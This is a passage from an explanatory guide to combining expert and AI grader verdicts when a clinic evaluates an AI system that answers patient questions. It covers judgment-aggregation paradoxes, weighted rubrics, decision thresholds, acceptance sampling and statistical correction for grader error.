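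Cooke designed the method for uncertain quantities, such as how far a disease will spread. Experts give ranges, and they are statistically accurate if the true values fall inside those ranges about as often as they predicted. In 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. The weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than combinations with equal weights. Part of this advantage tends to disappear on questions that weren't used to set the weights, so a fair comparison has to hold some questions back.

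For accept-or-reject verdicts, the clinic could estimate each grader's accuracy by mixing answers with known faults into their work. If graders make mistakes independently and are as likely to accept a bad answer as to reject a good one, the best weight for a grader who is right with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A grader who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first counts for more than five of the second.

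Estimating such weights reliably takes many test answers. If a grader gets 18 out of 20 right, her true accuracy could plausibly lie between 70% and 97%, which corresponds to weights from about 0.8 to 3.5. With so few test answers, the clinic may do better to exclude graders who clearly fail and weight the others equally.

Weighting also helps little when graders are about equally good and make the same mistakes. Kohli weighted the nine AI graders by their accuracy on answers with known labels, and the panel's score on the first dataset rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. On another dataset, the best single grader was right 84.2% of the time, while the panel was right 77.7% of the time with or without weights. Known answers can therefore be more useful for choosing one good grader than for weighting the votes of a panel.

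Calibration questions work for accuracy, where someone can look up the right dose. For completeness, whoever writes the "known" answers also chooses the standard. If the family doctor writes them, the emergency physician will score badly for demanding a list of symptoms, and the method will have the same flaw as the Dawid–Skene model. The test is fair if the medical director has already ruled on the list, because it then measures how well graders apply the clinic's rule.

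### Keeping the spread and choosing whose verdicts count

When the standards really conflict, the clinic can report the split, for example that 60% of graders accept a reply, instead of combining the verdicts. This avoids presenting a narrow majority's view as fact. But *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that someone who has to act needs to know who disagrees and why, not just how many do. If the 40% who object to a reply about headaches include every emergency physician on the panel, the director should probably interpret the result differently than if the objections were scattered across the panel.

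Their alternative is to choose openly whose verdicts count. They developed it for online comments that some people find toxic and others do not. They trained a model to predict how each labeller in a large group would rate a new comment. The user sets the makeup of a jury, typically of twelve people, by specifying characteristics such as gender, race or political views. The system draws matching labellers at random, predicts their ratings, and averages them. It repeats this process many times and reports the median of the averages.

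Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. Non-white people made up 2.9 times as large a share of these juries as of the original labellers, 74% of whom were white. Replacing the standard classifier with these juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments. An ordinary majority vote also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to do the labelling. Developers therefore often choose a jury without knowing it, and that choice can change outcomes on this scale.

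A clinic can use the idea with real graders. It might reserve two seats for family doctors, two for emergency physicians and one for a pharmacist. It can also vary the panel by reply, replacing a family doctor with a second pharmacist when the reply recommends a drug. Gordon and colleagues' system also calculates the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose a panel of twelve has seven family doctors, who all accept a reply, and five emergency physicians, who all reject it. Replacing one family doctor with an emergency physician produces a tie, and replacing two reverses the result, so the director would know that the acceptance depends on the mix of specialties.

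Predicted verdicts are less reliable than real ones. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual labellers were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone. An error of 0.61 is still large when a verdict is close to the pass mark. A prediction of a pharmacist's verdict also can't reflect a new kind of fault that the pharmacist would have caught.

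The more basic objection is that choosing a jury doesn't settle the dispute, because people who disagree about whether replies should list alarming symptoms will also disagree about how many emergency physicians belong on the panel. A director who picks the seats after seeing the verdicts can get almost any result, so the clinic has to set the composition beforehand and give reasons for it. Even then, a jury produces only a count or an average, so someone must also decide in advance whether, for example, seven of the twelve seats are enough to send a reply.

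## Combining criteria into one verdict

A majority vote settles one question at a time, but the clinic requires an answer to be accurate, complete and safe. The panel can vote on each criterion or on the whole answer. So far, the pharmacist has failed the ibuprofen answer on completeness, the emergency physician has failed it on safety, and the family doctor has passed it on all three criteria. Suppose the family doctor rereads the answer and fails it on accuracy, because its claim that an occasional dose is unlikely to harm most people is too sweeping.

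| Grader | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Would send the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | fail | pass | pass | no |
| Pharmacist | pass | fail | pass | no |
| Emergency physician | pass | pass | fail | no |
| Majority | pass | pass | pass | no |

Every criterion passes by two votes to one, so the answer meets all the clinic's requirements, yet every expert on the panel would reject it. The contradiction appears only when the clinic combines the experts' verdicts, because each expert's own verdicts are consistent.

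### The discursive dilemma

The problem first attracted attention in law. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, studied how courts with several judges reach decisions, and Kornhauser later named the problem the doctrinal paradox. In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, another thinks there was a breach but no valid contract, and a third thinks there were both. Two of the three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but two also find the defendant not liable.

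List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that the problem goes well beyond courts. The general version is now called the discursive dilemma. One of their examples has the same pattern as the clinic's table. Three workers who own a company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the plan only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker thinks a different condition isn't met, so all three oppose the plan, even though two of the three accept each condition.

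They also proved that no rule for combining judgements can meet all six of the following conditions. The theorem applies to two or more graders who judge at least two separate criteria and whether both are met. For each condition, the last column shows how a panel could avoid the problem by giving it up.

| Condition | Meaning | What giving it up looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any combination of verdicts from consistent graders | Use majority vote only when the graders' views line up in a certain way |
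| Anonymity | Swapping two graders' verdicts never changes the result | Let one person decide |
| Systematicity | The panel's view of a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement | Vote on the criteria and derive the overall verdict from them |
| Completeness | The panel accepts either each statement or its opposite | Leave some questions open |
| Consistency | The panel never accepts both a statement and its opposite | Tolerate a contradiction |
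| Deductive closure | The panel accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts | Pass every required criterion and still reject the answer |

A small example shows why the conditions conflict. One grader thinks an answer is both accurate and safe, another thinks it is only accurate, and a third thinks it is only safe. Three statements then have two supporters each: "it is accurate", "it is safe" and "it fails at least one of the two". Under anonymity and systematicity, the panel must treat equally supported statements the same way, so it must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the answer is both accurate and safe. It must then accept that the answer is accurate, which is one of the statements it has not accepted.

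List and Pettit consider the last two ways out too irrational to guide action. The others are usable but have drawbacks. Majority vote gives consistent verdicts if the graders can stand in a line so that, for each criterion, those who pass it are all on one side of those who fail it. With an odd number of graders, the majority's verdicts are then those of the person in the middle. The clinic's panel can't form such a line, because three graders are each alone in failing a criterion, and each would have to stand at one of the two ends.

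The clinic could let the medical director decide, perhaps only when the two counts conflict, or it could require more than a majority. List and Pettit report that the panel's judgements are consistent if each needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the graders, where *k* is the number of questions. With three criteria and an overall verdict, *k* is 4, so each judgement needs more than three quarters of the graders, which means all three must agree. The clinic's panel would then reject the answer without being able to say which criterion it fails.

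An acceptance test needs only one decision per answer, so most clinics will choose between voting on the criteria and voting only on the whole answer.

### Which vote is more often right

When an answer must meet every criterion and graders apply that rule, voting on the whole answer is stricter than voting on each criterion separately. If a majority accepts the whole answer, that same majority accepts it on each criterion. But an answer can win a majority on each criterion without a majority of graders accepting it on all of them.

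Alabert and Farré compare the two methods for two criteria in *The doctrinal paradox* (2018). They assume that each grader judges each criterion correctly with the same probability, above one half, and that all judgements are independent. The table applies these assumptions to three graders who are right 80% of the time, and extends them to three criteria.

| | Good answers rejected | Answers with one fault accepted |
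|---|---|---|
| Two criteria, vote on each | 19.7% | 9.3% |
| Two criteria, vote on the whole | 29.5% | 6.9% |
| Three criteria, vote on each | 28.1% | 8.3% |
| Three criteria, vote on the whole | 48.2% | 4.5% |

Alabert and Farré proved that for two criteria, voting on each gives a lower total of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, for any odd number of graders from three up and whatever their competence. If false acceptances are worse, the clinic can give them more weight. With three graders who are each right with probability *p*, voting on each criterion remains better until that weight exceeds *p* / (1 − *p*) times the weight on false rejections, or four times when *p* is 0.8. Larger panels raise this limit. The weight should also reflect how common each kind of answer is, since the false-acceptance rate matters more when most answers are faulty.

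Voting on the whole answer becomes very strict when there are many criteria, because a grader accepts a flawless answer only if she judges every criterion correctly. With 11 required criteria, the average in the GDP.xlsx benchmark, a grader who is right 90% of the time on each would accept only 31% of flawless answers. A larger panel would make this worse, because a majority would reject nearly every flawless answer.

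In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish between reaching the right decision and reaching it for the right reasons. Voting on each criterion separately is always better for reaching the right decision for the right reasons. To reject an inaccurate but safe answer this way, the panel needs a majority that spots the inaccuracy and a majority, possibly of different graders, that sees the answer is safe. When graders vote on the answer as a whole, the same majority has to judge both criteria correctly.

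A grader can also reject that answer for the wrong reason, because she thinks it is accurate but unsafe. Such lucky mistakes help voting on the whole answer, and Bovens and Rabinowicz found that this method can be right more often than voting on each criterion when there are few graders, they are not very competent, and acceptable cases are rare. Suppose accuracy and safety each hold for half of the answers, independently, so that a quarter are acceptable. Three graders who are right 80% of the time decide correctly on 90.1% of answers by voting on each criterion and on 89.1% by voting on the whole answer. Voting on the whole answer is better if the graders are right less than about 71% of the time. At 65%, it is correct on 77.0% of answers, compared with 75.8% for voting on each criterion. At 60%, the figures are 73.4% and 71.0%, but a clinic that rejected every answer unread would do better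 than either method, because it would be right 75% of the time.

These results help explain why it can be reasonable to send an answer that every grader would reject. Suppose three graders each fail an answer on a different one of three criteria, so each criterion gets two passes and one fail. If each criterion holds for 80% of the system's answers and each grader is right 80% of the time, the probability that a given criterion holds is 94%, and the probability that all three hold is 83%.

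That calculation treats a wrong pass and a wrong fail as equally likely. If graders mostly err by overlooking things, as the eye specialists did before they discussed their photographs, a single fail deserves much more attention. The calculation also assumes that each criterion has a correct verdict, so it can't help if the emergency physician is applying a different standard of safety.

A clinic may want to vote on the criteria but never overrule a unanimous panel. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* sets out when the only rules that meet both aims are ones that let one person or a fixed group decide. Giving every grader a veto on every criterion meets both aims, but with three criteria and three graders who are each right 80% of the time, a good answer would pass all nine judgments only 13% of the time.

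It is uncertain how often the two votes conflict in practice. *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005) suggests that conflicts are likely under plausible conditions, while *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes their practical importance as unclear. In the calculations above, conflicts affect 10% of good answers with two criteria and 20% with three. They may be rarer with real graders, because someone who dislikes an answer may fail it on every criterion.

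The wording of the rubric can change the result too. Suppose two of three graders fail an answer on safety, one because it leaves out a drug interaction and the other because it leaves out urgent symptoms. Safety fails by two to one. If the clinic splits safety into those two criteria, each passes by two to one. Splitting has the opposite effect when an answer can meet a requirement in either of two ways. If one grader thinks the answer meets it in the first way, another in the second, and the third in neither, the requirement passes as a whole but both parts fail. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe this instability as an open problem for voting on criteria.

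### Reasons and strategic grading

If the panel votes on each criterion, the clinic can tell the developer which ones the answer failed, and the developer can challenge that finding. A vote on the whole answer gives the panel no shared reasons. The clinic can still report each grader's reasons, but in the opening example a majority rejects each of those reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that graders who vote only on the whole answer may ignore a criterion or bring in private concerns without anyone noticing.

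However, voting on criteria is easier to manipulate than voting on the whole answer. Suppose the pharmacist wants the ibuprofen answer rejected because it leaves out the kidney warning. She expects her colleagues to pass it on completeness, but suspects that the emergency physician will fail it on safety. If she also fails it on safety, against her own judgement, their two votes form a majority and the answer is rejected. In a vote on the whole answer, she would have no reason to lie, because voting honestly to reject it is the best she can do.

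Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, analyse a university tenure vote with the same structure. They find that voting on criteria is safe from manipulation if the graders care about getting each criterion right. If graders care only about the final decision, voting on criteria and voting on the whole answer produce the same results in equilibrium, where no grader can gain by changing her vote. Graders who want to reject the answer can fail it on every criterion, which turns the vote on criteria into a vote on the whole.

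Even graders with a common goal may vote strategically. A grader's vote matters only when the others are nearly evenly split, and she may learn something about the answer from that split. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) proves that, for such graders, voting on criteria can do at least as well as voting on the whole, and sometimes better, though with many graders the gain is nearly always small. In the proof, graders use the criteria as a code, with one fixed set of marks for "accept" and another for "reject". The decision is then as good as in a vote on the whole, but the recorded marks don't explain it. The clinic can discourage this coding by hiding graders' verdicts from each other and requiring graders to quote the passage, or name the omission, behind each fail.

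Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggest that judges who face the paradox should hold a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges would first discuss, for example, whether the outcome matters more than the reasons, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. A court can do this case by case, but graders who already know the verdicts could pick the method that gives the result they want, so the clinic should choose a method before grading starts. Voting on the criteria suits a test where developers need reasons for the verdict, as long as a single fail on safety leads to a discussion before the answer goes out.

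### Weighted points

So far every criterion has been required. Many rubrics instead give points for each criterion and add them up, so strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another.

In *PRBench*, each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, excluding zero. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The expert first chooses one of six levels of severity and then a number within that level's range. "Critically important" criteria are worth 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7 and slightly important ones 1 to 3, with matching ranges for faults. The score for a response is:

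score = total weight of the criteria that are true / total of the positive weights

A response with every merit and no faults therefore scores 100%. Suppose the clinic uses this formula with a pass mark of 80%.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the interaction with lisinopril | +10 | yes | yes |
| Says when to seek medical help | +10 | yes | yes |
| Ten small merits, such as plain wording | +3 each | all ten | six |
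| Recommends a dose above the safe maximum | −10 | yes | no |
| Points out of 50 | | 40 | 38 |
| Score | | 80% | 76% |

Reply A passes even though its dose could poison the patient, while reply B is safe but fails. The dangerous dose subtracts 10 points, and the four extra small merits add 12. PRBench defines its most severe faults as those that make a response fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical, but its formula still lets other merits offset them. Such a sum may be reasonable for ranking models across hundreds of tasks, as PRBench does, but not for deciding whether to send a reply to a patient. The problem also gets worse as the rubric's total positive weight increases. If that total is 100, the same dose lowers the score by only 10 percentage points instead of 20.

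The way the formula turns points into a percentage matters too. A reply with the dangerous dose and no merits would score −20%. PRBench therefore offers a second version, which measures how far a response has come from the lowest possible score to the highest:

normalised score = (points − lowest possible points) / (highest possible points − lowest possible points)

The lowest possible total here is −10, so reply A scores 50/60, or 83%, and reply B scores 48/60, or 80%. Reply B now passes, although no grader has changed a verdict. Even a blank reply scores 17%, because it doesn't recommend a dangerous dose.

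The advantage of the normalised version is that a reply gets the same score whether a criterion names a fault or its absence. Suppose the clinic replaced "recommends a dose above the safe maximum" (−10) with "does not recommend a dose above the safe maximum" (+10). Reply B's score would rise from 76% to 80% under the original formula but stay at 80% under the normalised one. The clinic has to set its pass mark for whichever version it uses.

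### Required criteria and mixed schemes

A required criterion removes the trade-off, because strengths elsewhere can't make up for failing it. KWBench's mandatory criteria work this way, and so does the clinic's original rule that an answer must be accurate, complete and safe.

However, a single grading error on a required criterion can reject a good answer. If the panel correctly passes a good answer on each required criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the answer passes all of them 86% of the time when there are three and only 60% of the time when there are ten. The list of required criteria should therefore be short and precisely worded. A strict rule also fails both an answer that needs one more sentence and one that is wrong throughout, so it is a poor guide to progress.

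The clinic should ask its experts separately which faults would make them reject an otherwise perfect reply, rather than make the most important criteria in an existing points rubric mandatory. PRBench describes "critically important" criteria as ones without which a response would fail to address the question adequately. But a sample finance rubric has at least four criteria at this level, all worth 10 points, including one that the response gives at least three numerical warning triggers. An expert who rates that criterion "critical" when missing it lowers the score may not want an otherwise excellent response to fail for giving only two.

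A mixed scheme uses required criteria for those faults and points for the rest. The clinic could require a reply to explain the interaction, say when to seek help and recommend no dangerous dose, plus earn at least half of the small merits. Reply A would fail and reply B would pass. A less strict scheme caps the score of any reply with a serious fault at, say, 50%, which keeps it below the pass mark but still gives the developer a score. Another sets a minimum for each group of criteria, so that good style can't make up for poor accuracy, but one detail can make up for the lack of another in the same group. Each scheme adds a choice that experts may dispute, such as which faults are serious enough for the cap.

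### Same verdicts, different weights

Experts can agree on every criterion and still disagree about the answer. For example, the family doctor and the emergency physician might give the same reply identical verdicts on every criterion, but divide ten points of weight among the criteria differently.

| Criterion | Both graders' verdict | Family doctor's weight | Emergency physician's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
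| States the drug facts correctly | pass | 5 | 5 |
| Is short and plainly worded | pass | 4 | 1 |
| Names symptoms that need urgent care | fail | 1 | 4 |
| Score | | 90% | 60% |

With a pass mark of 70%, the family doctor accepts the reply and the emergency physician rejects it. They agree on every criterion, so a clinic that measured only percent agreement on the criteria would miss the dispute. If a family doctor wrote the rubric, its official weights may settle the dispute without anyone noticing.

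Averaging the two sets of weights gives a score of 75%, and the reply passes. But that result depends on who took part, as it does when a panel averages scores. Finding the weight at which the verdict changes is more useful. Here the reply passes if urgent symptoms are worth three points or fewer out of ten, so the medical director only has to decide whether they are worth more than that. The clinic can also rescore its sample replies with each expert's weights. If the verdict differs for only two replies out of 200, the clinic can leave the dispute for later.

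### Comparing the two kinds of verdict

To find out whether any of this affects its test, the clinic should ask every grader for a verdict on each criterion and an overall verdict with a short reason. The same grader has to give both, because the clinic wants to know whether her verdicts on the criteria explain her overall one. Separate groups of graders can reveal gaps in a rubric, but they can't show this. To check whether the verdicts given first sway those given second, graders could give the overall verdict first for a random half of the answers. If the two kinds of verdict match much more closely when the criteria come first, the order is influencing them.

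Suppose the clinic collects these results for 200 answers under its original rule, with all three criteria required.

| | Majority would send it | Majority would not send it |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion passes by majority | 150 | 18 |
| At least one criterion fails by majority | 2 | 30 |

Graders are supposed to accept an answer only if they passed it on every criterion. For each of the two answers in the bottom left, a grader failed the answer on a required criterion but would still send it. Either the grader made a mistake or doesn't consider the criterion essential.

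Explaining the 18 answers in the top right requires checking the individual verdicts. Suppose that for 11 of them, every grader who rejected the answer had failed it on at least one criterion. If the other graders also followed the rule, these are cases of the discursive dilemma, and the conflict comes from the method of counting. For the other seven, at least one grader passed the answer on all three criteria and still rejected it, so those graders' reasons may point to a requirement missing from the rubric.

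With a points rubric, the clinic can look for graders who agreed on every criterion but reached opposite overall verdicts. If these graders cite only rubric criteria in their written reasons, they probably weight the criteria differently. If they cite anything else, the rubric may be incomplete.

The choice of method can also determine whether the clinic uses the system. In the table, voting on the criteria accepts 168 of the 200 answers, while voting on each answer as a whole accepts 152. If the clinic required at least 160 answers to pass, it would use the system under the first method but not the second.

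## From verdicts to a decision: error costs, thresholds and sample size

However the clinic counts votes, it still has to decide how much support an answer needs before it goes out, and how many answers must pass before patients use the system. It is better to base these thresholds on how serious each kind of mistake is and how often graders make it than to pick round numbers such as two out of three or 190 out of 200, which are hard to defend.

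### The threshold for one output

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is acceptable, given the verdicts and everything else the clinic knows. If the clinic sends the answer, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false acceptance. If the clinic holds it back, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a false rejection. Sending is cheaper when:

*p* > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

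If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so the medical director can set it by saying how many good answers the clinic would rewrite by hand to keep one bad answer from going out, without putting a price on harm to a patient.

The next step is to turn the verdicts on an answer into a probability that it is good. The table uses the graders from the earlier comparison of voting rules, who each independently accept 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The probability also depends on the share of the system's answers that are good.

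| Graders who accept | *p* if 20% of answers are good | *p* if 50% are good | *p* if 80% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 95.8% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Two | 38.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| One | 1.7% | 6.6% | 22.0% |

With a threshold of 0.9, a majority is just enough when 80% of the system's answers are good, but the clinic needs unanimity when only half are. Even if both kinds of error are equally bad, a majority is not enough for a system that is right only 20% of the time. A single acceptance can be enough when false acceptances do little harm, for example because a pharmacist will read the reply again. If a false rejection is four times as bad as a false acceptance, the threshold is 0.2, and one vote out of three is enough for the best of these systems.

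A veto makes sense when one grader is much better at catching bad answers. Suppose the pharmacist accepts only 5% of bad answers, the other two accept 20%, and 80% of all answers are good. If she rejects an answer that both colleagues accept, *p* is 89.5%, just under the 90% threshold. If she and one colleague accept it, *p* is 97.6%. If she alone accepts it, *p* is 53%. The best rule is therefore a majority vote with a veto for the pharmacist.

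These probabilities are too high for unanimous panels whose members share blind spots. When graders disagree about the standard, the probabilities are meaningless until the director has ruled on it. Because a wrong dose is worse than clumsy wording, the clinic could require unanimity on safety and a majority on style.

### When good outputs are rare

Some systems produce very few acceptable outputs, as the first agents on the Remote Labor Index did. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are good, a grader who accepts 90% of good outputs and rejects 97% of bad ones will accept 18 good outputs and about 29 bad ones. The reported acceptance rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true 2%, and only 38% of the accepted outputs are good.

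| Procedure | Outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are good | Good outputs lost | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 4.7% | 38% | 10% | 1,000 |
| Majority of three | 2.2% | 88% | 3% | 3,000 |
| One grader, then a second for every acceptance | 1.7% | 95% | 19% | 1,047 |

Rechecking every acceptance takes little work because there are so few. But it rejects more good outputs than a majority vote does and can only lower the acceptance rate, so it suits tests where false acceptances are the main worry.

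Mazeika and colleagues recheck every success on the Remote Labor Index because a single false acceptance can distort their results. One of their measures, "autoflation", is the fall in the projects' total price when each goes to the cheapest method that succeeds. Some projects each cost more than $10,000 out of a total of about $144,000, so one false acceptance could wrongly cut the total price by about 7%.

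The problem shrinks as systems improve. The Decoder reported a top rate of about 16% for the Remote Labor Index in July 2026. If 16% of outputs are good, the single grader in the example accepts 16.9% of all outputs, and 85% of those are good.

### When to ask another expert

The clinic can also pay for another opinion before it decides. With majority voting, a third verdict matters only if the first two differ, so the clinic can start with two graders and call in a third only when they disagree. The result is the same as if all three had graded every answer. With the graders from the first table and 80% good answers, the first two disagree on about 42 of 200 answers, so the clinic needs about 442 verdicts instead of 600.

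A third yes-or-no vote always produces a majority, but the decision can still be close. About 28 of those 42 answers end with two votes to accept and one to reject, which puts *p* at 0.91, just above the threshold of 0.9. If a false rejection counts as 1 and a false acceptance as 9, the expected loss is 0.81 from sending such an answer and 0.91 from holding it back. A specialist panel that is always right is therefore worth using here if it costs less than 0.81 on the same scale. For an answer that the first two graders both accept, that limit falls to 0.11.

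Sending the 28 narrow acceptances to the panel would cut the expected number of bad answers that go out from about four to between one and two. The remaining bad answers are ones that the first two graders both wrongly accepted, and only a random audit would find them. The panel should also see any answer on which the third grader abstains or gives a reason that suggests a different standard.

The third person to grade an answer should not know that the first two disagreed about it, since the disagreement alone suggests that something may be wrong with the answer. To hide this, the clinic can mix in some answers on which the first two agreed.

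Escalation should also not depend on which verdict is convenient. If the clinic asks for a second opinion only when a grader rejects an answer, and sends the answer if the second grader accepts it, the share of bad answers it sends rises from 20% with one grader to 36%. Rechecking only one kind of verdict is reasonable when it guards against the worse mistake, as on the Remote Labor Index, but it has to be a deliberate choice.

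### Approving a system from a sample

To approve the system itself, the clinic has to infer the system's failure rate from a sample. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that 59 randomly chosen answers would all pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Passing 59 out of 59 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. The clinic needs 299 passes in a row if the limit is 1%, and about 3,000 if a dangerous fault must occur in fewer than one answer in 1,000.

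A plan that allows no failures protects patients, but a developer's good system can be rejected for a single failure. A larger sample can keep the consumer risk (the chance that a bad system passes) at 5% while reducing the producer risk (the chance that a good one fails).

| Answers graded | Failures allowed | Chance that a system with a 5% failure rate passes | Chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes |
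|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 96% |

The clinic's original rule, at least 190 passes out of 200, is much weaker than a 5% limit on the failure rate. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time would meet it more than half the time, and a result of 190 shows only that the failure rate is below about 8%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the clinic would have to require at least 196 passes.

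All of this assumes that the sample resembles the questions patients will ask, and that graders make no mistakes. If graders wrongly fail 2% of good answers, even a perfect system has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 answers without a failure. Allowing 4 failures in 181 answers raises that chance to 70%. Keeping the 59-answer test but having three independent graders decide each answer by majority raises it to 93%, because the majority wrongly fails only about one good answer in 850.

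Missed faults have the opposite effect. If graders catch 80% of bad answers, a run of 59 passes shows only that the true failure rate is below 5% / 0.8, or about 6%. If they catch 20%, the limit is 25%. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on AI graders that check transaction agents, argues that a report of zero failures puts no limit on the true rate unless independent human data show how many failures the grader misses. It also calculates that a report of 10% failures could mean a true rate of about 50%, but only as an illustration, because the paper measured the grader's misses per type of fault and not per turn of conversation.

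### Correcting for grader error

A clinic that knows its graders' error rates can correct the observed pass rate, which counts the bad answers graders accept as well as the good ones. Sensitivity is the share of good answers accepted, and specificity is the share of bad answers rejected.

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI graders:

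true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If single graders with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 pass 85% of the answers, the corrected pass rate is 0.65 / 0.7, or 93%. If they pass 60%, the corrected rate is 57%. Even a perfect system would average a 90% pass rate with these graders, so an uncorrected pass mark of 95% would reject nearly every system.

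When good outputs are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. In the earlier example, with an observed rate of 4.74%, the correction gives the right answer of 2% if the specificity is 97%. If the clinic instead estimated the specificity at 96%, the corrected rate would be 0.9%, and at 98% it would be 3.1%. Measuring a specificity near 97% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 outputs known to be bad. An equal error in the sensitivity would hardly matter, because so few outputs are good. It therefore helps to choose the mix of calibration examples (outputs with known answers) to suit the expected pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to adapt this mix to shorten the confidence interval.

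The correction also breaks down when graders can barely tell good from bad. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point change in the observed rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the experts' pass rate and uses the cheaper grader only to adjust it:

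estimate = experts' pass rate on a subset + λ × (ordinary graders' pass rate on the full sample − their pass rate on the subset)

The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If a specialist panel passes 90% of a subset, ordinary graders pass 84% of the subset and 80% of the full sample, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 90% + 0.5 × (80% − 84%) = 88%. The estimate is slightly below the panel's figure because the ordinary graders passed a larger share of the subset than of the full sample. If the ordinary graders' verdicts are nearly useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate rests almost entirely on the panel.

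The advantage of Rogan and Gladen's formula is that the clinic can in principle reuse the error rates when it tests another system. This assumes that graders err equally often on both systems, which may not hold if the new one writes more persuasively. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* relied on a similar assumption when an AI grader judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The researchers estimated the grader's sensitivity (0.871) from only 70 pairs and its specificity (0.968) from only 94. None of these pairs compared two human reviewers, but the researchers applied the correction to such pairs too. They called the assumption plausible but untested. They did allow for the small calibration set by redrawing both error rates in each of the 10,000 simulated samples behind their confidence intervals. Unless the clinic does the same, its corrected pass rate will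 look more certain than it is.

### More outputs or more graders

If the clinic can afford 600 verdicts, it can have one grader judge each of 600 answers or three judge each of 200. For estimating an average pass rate, one grader per answer is better. If *r* is the single-grader reliability (the ICC) and *k* is the number of graders per answer, the variance of the average is:

variance of one verdict × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / total number of verdicts

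For a fixed number of verdicts, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is smallest when *k* is 1, meaning one grader per answer. With a pass rate of 77% and a reliability of 0.38, about the figures for the physicians' verdicts in HealthBench, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for 600 answers with one grader each and 2.3 points for 200 answers with three.

The formula leaves out the cost of producing outputs, which can be high for large projects. It also assumes a different random grader for each verdict. If three people do all the grading, having them judge more answers will not average out their personal strictness, and a clinic that ignores this will be overconfident.

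*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tested how much this matters when researchers compare two AI models. Some of its simulations drew verdicts for each item separately, while others tracked each rater's behavior across items. Tracking raters increased both the budget needed for a statistically significant result and the best number of raters per item. On one measure, the best number rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a set on toxic language. People judge such content by different standards, so the numbers would probably be lower for drug facts.

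Extra graders eventually add little. In simulated image-labelling tasks, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports steep gains in consensus from the first few graders and clearly smaller gains beyond six to eight. Consensus was noticeably lower when graders were split into two sizeable groups with different labelling conventions, such as three against three, even when there were more graders in total.

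When a clinic is deciding about a single output, grading other outputs doesn't help, and the number of graders should depend on the error rate the clinic can tolerate. *Minority Reports* (2025) looks for the smallest odd number of repeat labels that meets an error target, then checks whether skipping some of the labelling in advance would meet it more cheaply. For the independent graders in the jury-theorem example, who are each right 80% of the time, a 5% target requires seven graders, because a majority of five is wrong slightly more than 5% of the time.

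A clinic deciding whether to approve a system can combine the two approaches. It can spread most of its verdicts over many answers and graders, and have a panel judge a smaller subset closely to measure the graders' error rates.

### Human work as the pass mark

An absolute pass mark is hard to interpret when experts are strict with everyone. The open-source maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of human changes. The clinic could mix replies written by its own pharmacists into the sample, hide who wrote what, and require the AI system's replies to be accepted about as often as theirs. If the experts accept 80% of the pharmacists' replies, a 95% pass mark for the system would be higher than the staff achieve.

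To show that the system does "about as well", the clinic needs a large sample and a margin, which is the largest shortfall it would accept. If it grades 200 replies of each kind and accepts 80% of both, it can be 95% confident only that the system's acceptance rate is no more than 6.6 percentage points lower. If the two are in fact equally good, the clinic needs about 790 replies of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing that the system is at most five points worse.

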